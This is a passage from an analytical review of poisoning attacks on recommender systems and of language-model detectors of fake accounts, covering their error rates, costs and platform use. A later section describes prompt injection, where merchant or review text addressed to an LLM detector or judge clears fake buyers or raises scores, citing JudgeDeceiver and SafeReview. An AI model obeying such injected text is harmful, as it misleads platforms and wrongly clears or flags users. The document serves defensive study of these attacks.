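A platform might not need a language model to detect Gu and colleagues' attack. The average book in their data has about 12 interactions. If the target were such a book and all 172 fake users rated it, as the design suggests, its total would jump to about 184. The platform could spot that jump by counting new buyers, although it would still have to decide whether the interest was genuine.

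Gu and colleagues also found that the attack worked better on items from the least popular fifth of the catalogue, and that the least active fifth of users were more exposed to it. Those unpopular items also have the largest proportional jump in buyers, so the trace that the fake users leave as a group is clearest on the items where the attack worked best.

### More typical than genuine users

Attackers can imitate real users without a language model. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents DLDA, which generates fake histories with a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators. The attacker has a random quarter of the platform's interactions, no information about what the items are, and a 1% budget.

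Qiao and colleagues tested DLDA with unpopular target items on five recommenders and three datasets, and it had the highest T-HR@50 in all 15 tests. On MovieLens-1M with NGCF, a graph-based recommender, it reached 0.83% of users, or about 50 people, compared with 0.39% for the best older attack. Its lead was often much smaller. With another recommender on the same data, it reached 0.59%, compared with 0.57%.

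The table shows two of the measures used to assess stealth on MovieLens-100K. The first is how far a user's embedding lies from the centre of the genuine users, adjusted for how much genuine users normally vary. The second estimates how common genuine users are near the user's embedding. AUSH and CLeaR are older attacks.

| Users | Distance, mean | Distance, variance | Likelihood, mean | Likelihood, variance |
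|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 1.628 | 0.345 | 0.688 | 0.122 |
| CLeaR | 1.594 | 0.847 | 0.518 | 0.319 |
| AUSH | 1.027 | 0.005 | 0.874 | 0.001 |
| DLDA | 1.133 | 0.029 | 0.825 | 0.005 |

Qiao and colleagues count a short distance and a high likelihood as signs of stealth. They are right if the detector looks for outliers. DLDA's fake users are closer to the centre than the average genuine user, so such a detector would rank them among the least suspicious accounts.

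But the fake users' distances have only a twelfth of the variance of genuine users' distances, which suggests a weakness. A 1% budget on this dataset is nine accounts. If distances followed a normal distribution, nine genuine users drawn at random would have distances this similar only about once in 2,000 draws.

A platform can't identify the fake users by their similarity alone, because among 942 users it could easily find nine genuine ones who are just as similar. It would need a reason to examine the nine fake users together, and their shared target item provides one. The platform could check the buyers of each item for unusually low variety. Genuine fans of an item also resemble one another, so it would have to learn how much variety is normal for such groups. None of the stealth scores that Qiao and colleagues report combines the accounts that share a target item.

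DLDA includes a setting that makes the fake users differ more from one another, which directly tests the trade-off between influence and resemblance. On data from the review site Douban, switching it off raised exposure from about 0.29% to 0.36%, because the fake users became more alike and reinforced one another's effect. On the two film datasets, switching it off slightly reduced exposure. Making the fake users differ very strongly reduced exposure on all three datasets. The evidence for a trade-off is mixed, and most of these differences are small. On MovieLens-100K, the drop from the best setting to the most extreme one was equivalent to about one user.

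*IndirectAD* found a similar problem with FAP, measured by the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake user a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. FAP's highest was 0.22, so it usually rated the genuine user as more suspicious. Reversing the scores would have raised the AUC to 0.78, but a platform that reversed them in advance would have missed the attacks that FAP normally catches.

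### Attacks with five or ten accounts

An attack that uses few fake accounts leaves less evidence to combine. *IndirectAD* promotes the target item through another item that the intended audience is more likely to accept. On Amazon book data, ten fake accounts put the target in the top 20 for 1.14% of a chosen group of readers with similar tastes, and five accounts did so for 0.38%. The older attack it was compared with put the target in the top 20 for none of them. The percentages for this group are all multiples of 1/1,050, so 1.14% is probably 12 readers and 0.38% is probably 4.

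So each fake account reached about one person. The attack is hard to detect partly because it has so little effect. These results don't show whether the shares would be the same on a platform with millions of users.

Linking the two items in every fake history creates a pattern that a detector can look for, so the researchers also tried linking them in only some of the histories. To measure detection, they used a simple statistical method that scores each account by how often its pairs of items occur together across the platform. Hit ratios are in percent.

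| Fake users with both items | Hit ratio, 10 accounts | AUC, 10 accounts | Hit ratio, 5 accounts | AUC, 5 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.738 | 0.721 | 0.186 | 0.669 |
| 70% | 0.552 | 0.674 | 0.273 | 0.559 |
| 50% | 0.612 | 0.725 | 0.197 | 0.592 |
| 30% | 0.404 | 0.614 | 0.202 | 0.592 |
| Older attack | 0.306 | 0.602 | 0.153 | 0.552 |

With ten accounts, going from 100% to 30% reduced the attacker's exposure by 45% and made the accounts harder to detect. The 50% result doesn't fit a smooth trade-off, though, and with five accounts the hit ratios vary too much between runs to show one. In another test that appears to use the same settings, the ten-account attack reached 0.40% instead of 0.74%, and the older attack reached nobody.

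Even the highest AUC in the table, 0.725, is too low to be of much use to a platform. If the scores of fake and genuine users followed normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that flagged 1% of genuine users would catch about 7% of the fake ones. On this dataset, that threshold would flag about 220 genuine readers and probably none of the ten fake accounts.

The researchers suggest watching for sudden changes in how often pairs of items occur together, especially when one of them is unpopular. This check looks at accounts together, so a pair that goes from no shared buyers to ten might stand out even if each buyer's history looks ordinary. An increase to only five would be harder to distinguish from chance.

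### Genuine histories with altered content

An attacker who takes over existing accounts has even less need to imitate anyone, since most of each history is real. *VENOMREC* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls 0.1% of a platform's users and can change both their histories and the text and pictures they contribute. On Amazon clothing data, that is about 39 of 39,387 accounts. The recommender, VIP5, uses a language model to process item text and images along with users' histories.

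Without an attack, the target items were in nobody's top 20. Changing only the accounts' histories put them in the top 20 for 26.7% of users. Altering pictures too raised this share to 41.7%, and altering text as well raised it to 56.2%. Coordinating the text and picture changes raised it to 71.7%.

These percentages are probably not comparable with the hit ratios for other attacks, because VIP5 likely ranked only a short list of candidates, where any item has a much better chance of reaching the top 20. It placed the right item in the top 20 for 34% of users, which would be remarkable if it had ranked all 23,033 products in the catalogue.

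Guan and colleagues then tested three defences. One, a filter that looks for unusual user histories, had essentially no effect on the target items' exposure, which went from 0.7170 to 0.7174. They explain that the filter examines histories and does not clean the altered item content. Deleting an account should also remove its content if that content enters training only through the account. The filter must therefore have missed most of the compromised accounts or left their content in the data.

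The two text filters did slightly better. The better one, which targets rare words, reduced exposure to 0.6820. In a second test with a different kind of prompt, it reduced exposure from 0.7317 to 0.6357. Neither could correct the pictures.

LoRec's approach would have the same problem wherever altered text and pictures stay attached to the item. Giving less weight to the accounts that supplied them would limit what the recommender learns from those accounts' histories, but the item would still have its misleading description when the recommender trained on other users.

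### Learning from mistakes

A detector that keeps learning might adapt as fake users become more convincing. GuardAgent, Yang and colleagues' detector of manipulated item text, starts with rules for common tricks, such as exaggerated claims and false urgency, and revises the rules after each batch of mistakes.

For each pair of texts that the detector got wrong, it looks for ordinary marketing language that led it to flag the honest text and signs of manipulation that it missed in the other. It then strengthens rules about signs it missed repeatedly and weakens or qualifies rules that match honest text. It works in batches so that one odd example doesn't distort the rules, and it revises old rules before adding new ones so that the list doesn't grow without limit.

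Yang and colleagues report that GuardAgent performs better than existing detectors and generalises well to new attacks. They found that existing detectors tended either to pass almost everything or to raise too many false alarms. However, these results are for item text rather than accounts.

The method would be difficult to apply to accounts because it needs the correct answer after every decision. Researchers running an experiment know which text they manipulated, but a platform often doesn't know which of its users are fake, and it is least likely to find out about the ones that imitate genuine users best.

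The feedback a detector gets would overrepresent genuine users it wrongly flagged. Suppose it misses 40 fake users and wrongly flags 50 genuine ones. Thirty of the genuine users appeal successfully, and investigators find four of the missed fakes. Misses are 44% of the detector's mistakes but only 12% of the mistakes it can learn from. Revising its rules from this feedback would therefore tend to make it more lenient. The four fakes would also probably be the least convincing of the 40, so the detector would learn little about the others.

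A platform could add simulated fake users to the feedback, including language-model agents like those of Gu and colleagues. The detector could then learn from the many fake users it missed, but these would cover only the attacks the platform had thought to simulate.

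## False alarms, cost and use on a live platform

SemanticShield wrongly flagged about 4 of the 6,040 genuine users in MovieLens-1M. On a platform with 100 million accounts, the same false alarm rate would mean about 70,000 wrongly flagged people. How serious that is depends on how many fake accounts the platform has.

### How often an accusation is right

Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really are fake. If π is the share of all accounts that are fake, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then:

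$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table applies the MovieLens-1M results of Li and colleagues to 100 million accounts.

| Detector | Share fake | Fake accounts flagged | Genuine accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Llama (92.70% / 0.72%) | 1% | 927,000 | 712,800 | 57% |
| Untuned Llama | 0.1% | 92,700 | 719,280 | 11% |
| SemanticShield (100% / 0.07%) | 1% | 1,000,000 | 69,300 | 94% |
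| SemanticShield | 0.1% | 100,000 | 69,930 | 59% |

The false alarm rates were higher on the clothing data, so precision is much lower. If 1% of accounts are fake, precision drops to 29% for the untuned model and 66% for SemanticShield. If 0.1% are fake, it drops to 4% and 16%.

Even the film figures are uncertain, because the false alarm rate is estimated from only four mistakes. That count is compatible with an actual rate anywhere between about 0.02% and 0.17%, which would put SemanticShield's 59% between 37% and 85%.

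Nobody has published the share of accounts on a large platform that try to steer recommendations. Meta estimates that 5% of Facebook accounts are fake accounts of any kind. If the share trying to steer recommendations were also 5%, even the untuned model would have a precision of 87%. But that share could be far lower, which would reduce the precision.

If 0.1% of accounts were fake, a platform that deleted every account flagged by the untuned model would lose almost eight genuine customers for each fake one. Giving flagged accounts less weight in training would do little harm to the recommender as a whole, since only 0.72% of genuine users are flagged. Those users would keep their accounts and still get recommendations, although someone flagged repeatedly could lose nearly all influence on what the recommender learns.

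Human review of those 812,000 accounts, at five minutes each, would keep about 42 people busy for a year. SemanticShield's shorter list would need about nine. Reviewers would also need more than the purchase history, which is the same limited evidence the model used. Sign-in or payment records could help, because a second check is powerful when its errors are independent of the first check's. Such a check would raise precision from 11% to 84% if it caught 80% of fake users and wrongly flagged 2% of genuine ones. It therefore makes sense to reduce an account's weight in training on suspicion alone, but to delete it only when separate evidence also suggests it is fake.

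### Who is likely to be flagged wrongly

Li and colleagues report false alarms by dataset and attack, but not by type of user. The untuned model's false alarm rate was three times as high for clothing shoppers as for film viewers, possibly because people buy clothes for others. The clothing test covered only the most active of about 2.5 million users, so it provides almost no evidence about people with few purchases.

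SemanticShield's filters are more likely to wrongly flag customers with short histories. Two customers who have each bought only the same bestseller have identical rows in the table, so their similarity is 1 and the similarity filter flags both at any threshold below 1. The popularity filter also flags short histories more easily. Suppose each purchase has a 5% chance of being obscure, and the filter flags histories that are at least 30% obscure. A customer with three purchases is flagged if even one is obscure, which has a 14% chance of happening. For a customer with 166 purchases, the chance of being flagged is practically zero.

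People with niche tastes trigger the popularity filter by definition. The language model may still classify them as genuine, but it probably has less information about the products they buy. These effects follow from the design, and nobody has measured how many genuine users they harm.

The risk of false alarms for other groups is more speculative. A shared account mixes several people's tastes, which could look incoherent to an auditor. Items described in less common languages may be harder for a model to interpret. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) states that its newer systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages, but gives no error rates by language.

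Detectors that use reviews might well flag careful writers and people who use software to correct their writing in a second language. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Using AI to catch AI* (2025) describes detectors that caught more than 97% of machine-written reviews, and names flawless spelling and grammar as a major warning sign, but gives no false alarm rate.

Hijacked accounts are hard to handle because they mix the real owner's activity with the hijacker's. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, describes Athenia Rodney, whose accounts Meta deleted over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. Camille Hanson lost accounts with nearly a million followers that she and her husband used for their English-teaching business, and Meta rejected her appeal a week later. Neither case involved a recommender's training data, but both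 show how much a wrong deletion can harm an account's owner.

Meta told reporters that its new moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff, and that older tools had banned the five accounts the *New York Times* asked about. Constantin describes Hanson's appeal as automated, but Meta said in its March announcement that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

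### ReliGRec changes the recommendations instead

A platform can avoid punishing unusual customers by treating odd behaviour as weak evidence and responding mildly. *ReliGRec* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this in a recommender built on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the small language model that Li and colleagues also used. The language model generates a code for the item it recommends. A separate network estimates each user's risk from the order of their purchases and how their connections to items change over time.

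If the risk score is below 0.5, the language model gets a simple prompt asking for a recommendation. Otherwise it gets a cautious prompt, which warns that the history may be unreliable and asks the model to rely on stable, long-term interests. The method doesn't remove any accounts or reduce any user's weight in training.

The risk labels come from votes on users' reviews. On Amazon beauty products, a review counts as low risk if more than 85% of its votes are "helpful" and high risk if fewer than 40% are. A user with at least three labelled reviews gets the label that most of them have. Yang, Chen and colleagues say explicitly that this doesn't identify fraud. An unpopular opinion can also earn unhelpful votes.

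The risk scores predicted even these labels poorly. A randomly chosen high-risk user scored above a randomly chosen low-risk one 58% of the time on the beauty data and 65.5% of the time on Yelp, compared with 50% for guessing. The F1 score on the beauty data was 0.365. About 21% of the labelled users were high risk, so calling everyone high risk would have scored about 0.347.

GraphRfi did no better than guessing on the beauty data. This is consistent with the suspicion that it succeeded earlier on Amazon data because its inputs included the vote counts.

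The next table shows how the choice of prompt affected recommendations on the beauty data. NDCG@10 measures whether the right item is in the top ten and how high it ranks.

| Who gets the cautious prompt | NDCG@10 | Seconds per user |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.0379 | 0.460 |
| Everyone | 0.0360 | 0.548 |
| Users with high risk scores (66.9%) | 0.0370 | 0.479 |
| The same number of users, chosen at random | 0.0366 | not reported |

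Giving everyone the simple prompt worked best and cost least. Choosing users by risk score did no better than the upper end of the results from choosing them at random. The full ReliGRec system beat the other recommenders on beauty products, but the routing can't be the reason, since ReliGRec performed better without it.

Even with accurate risk scores, the cautious prompt would do little against poisoning. It changes the recommendations a suspicious user sees, which an attacker doesn't care about, while the fake history still has its full influence on everyone else. Yang, Chen and colleagues did not test an attack, so their idea is better seen as a gentle way to treat genuine customers with messy histories than as a defence.

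### The cost of reading histories

Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts with 50 items each, and each item's title and a few features take 30 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). With 500 tokens of instructions, the prompt for each account is 2,000 tokens long. If the model writes 300 tokens of reasoning and a verdict per account, checking every account once takes 200 billion input tokens and 30 billion output tokens.

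Prices differ greatly between models. At an illustrative $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, the pass costs $350,000. The written reasoning accounts for 43% of that, so a detector that returned only a label would be much cheaper. Including full product descriptions could raise the cost several-fold.

Filtering users first saves a lot of money, though perhaps less than hoped. On the clothing data, SemanticShield wrongly flagged 0.51% of genuine users, and Li and colleagues report that fewer than 5% of its verdicts on the users the filters sent to the model were wrong. These figures imply that the filters sent at least a tenth of all users to the model. At that rate, the pass would still cost $35,000.

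The similarity filter also takes a lot of computation at this scale, because it compares every pair of users. MovieLens-1M has 18 million pairs, while a platform with 100 million accounts has 5 quadrillion, which would take 58 days to check at a billion comparisons per second. A real platform would need an approximate search that skips most pairs, at the risk of missing some matches.

Small models help more, because a model with 1.5 billion parameters needs roughly a forty-seventh as much computation per token as one with 70 billion. Even so, at ReliGRec's 0.46 seconds per user, processing 100 million users would take 532 days on the same hardware. This is only a rough guide to how long an audit would take, because ReliGRec searches through 50 candidate recommendations at a time, while an auditor writes out its reasoning.

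Wang and colleagues describe two other ways to save money in a related task, removing accidental clicks and other noise. LLMHD uses a language model only for the difficult cases that a conventional method picks out. RuleAgent uses a language model to discover rules, which then run without it. LoRec could probably save money in a similar way. Its calibrator needs Llama 2's embeddings for training but not for calculating scores, so a platform could try running Llama 2 on only a sample of users, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

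Histories keep growing, so they have to be checked repeatedly. Without any filter, monthly passes would cost $4.2 million a year and daily ones $128 million. Reading a history after every purchase is especially wasteful, because the model has to process all the old items again. By the time a customer had bought 50 items, the model would have processed 1,275. Reading a history only when it had doubled in length would cut this to 63, but a customer with 32 items would not be checked again until the 64th.

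Frequent audits also produce more false alarms. If each monthly audit wrongly flagged 0.72% of genuine users, and its errors were independent of earlier ones, 8.3% of genuine users would be flagged at least once in a year. If the audits wrongly flagged the same users every month, the figure would stay at 0.72%.

### Evidence written by interested parties

Merchants write item titles and descriptions, and customers write reviews. If a detector includes this text in its prompt, the language model can't always distinguish it from instructions. Someone can therefore try to influence the verdict by writing text addressed to the model, which is known as prompt injection. The same item text appears in the prompt for everyone who bought the item, so one successful injection could clear all its fake buyers, and could also get genuine buyers flagged.

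The evidence on how well defences work comes from other uses of language models. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) covers models that grade or rank text. In the study that introduced an attack called JudgeDeceiver, three methods of detecting injected text missed between 40% and 100% of cases. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), a plain request to a language model to look for injections caught every one tested. A different wording of the request caused many false alarms on sensitive text, so small changes to such a screen can greatly affect its results. The screen would also need testing against text written to get past it.

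A stronger approach is to train the defender against an attacker that keeps improving. *SafeReview* (2026) does this for language models that review scientific papers. In each round, one model learns to write hidden text that raises a paper's score, and the reviewing model learns to resist it. In *RoLLMRec*, Shehmir and Kashef (2026) filter prompts and score how trustworthy a language-model recommender's inputs are. They report a top-ten hit rate above 0.63 under a 10% prompt-injection attack. Their result is for recommendations, and attackers have a more direct interest in a fraud detector's answer.

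Nobody seems to have measured how easily item text could mislead SemanticShield or LoRec. A simple experiment would be to run each audit twice, once with the merchant's text and once with only the product category, and count how often the verdict changes. A platform could use the same comparison as a safeguard before deleting an account, and would need to pay for the second audit only in those cases.

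### What platforms have disclosed

Large platforms now use language models for related tasks. Reddit announced in July 2026 that it uses them from the moment someone creates an account to find "highly subtle, coordinated patterns of fake behavior", as quoted in Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. Engadget reports that Reddit deals with about two million inauthentic votes a day, and The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) adds 25,000 spammy posts and comments. Of these, the votes most resemble the fake behaviour that poisons a recommender.

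Engadget and The Star both report that users' exposure to spam fell 20% in the first quarter, but Engadget compares the quarter with the previous three months and The Star with a year earlier. Neither figure measures how much the language models contributed to the fall.

Amazon uses language models to look for signs that someone paid for a review, and graph neural networks to find groups of bad actors. Its systems also check sign-in activity and ties between accounts, data that the academic detectors usually lack. Amazon publishes large counts of blocked reviews without error rates.

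Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a test in which language models detected celebrity impersonation better than its existing automation and human reviewers did. By March 2026, Meta was reporting that AI had cut user reports of high-profile impersonation by 80%. These results are encouraging, but fake shoppers imitate nobody in particular, so a platform can't check them against a real person's name and face as it can with celebrity impersonators.

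Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its content removals at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. These figures cover posts and other content, but a similar figure for fake accounts would be useful. Meta removed 1.1 billion accounts as fake in one quarter, so even 99% precision would mean 11 million mistaken removals.

Meta's *Scam Protection Center* says that, of the accounts Meta removed as fake, it found 99.9% before anyone reported them. The percentage leaves out fake accounts that Meta never found, so it is not a detection rate. It also counts a wrongly removed genuine account as a success if nobody had reported it.

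A platform can estimate precision fairly easily by investigating a random sample of flagged accounts, but the detection rate is much harder to estimate. In the example with 0.1% fake accounts, the untuned model would miss 7,300 fakes. These would be spread among 99 million unflagged accounts, or about one in 13,600, so investigators could check 10,000 unflagged accounts and quite possibly find none. A platform could instead add simulated fake users to a private copy of its data, count how many the detector caught, and measure how far the target items rose. That would give it a detection rate for the attacks it simulated. None of these companies has published such a rate.
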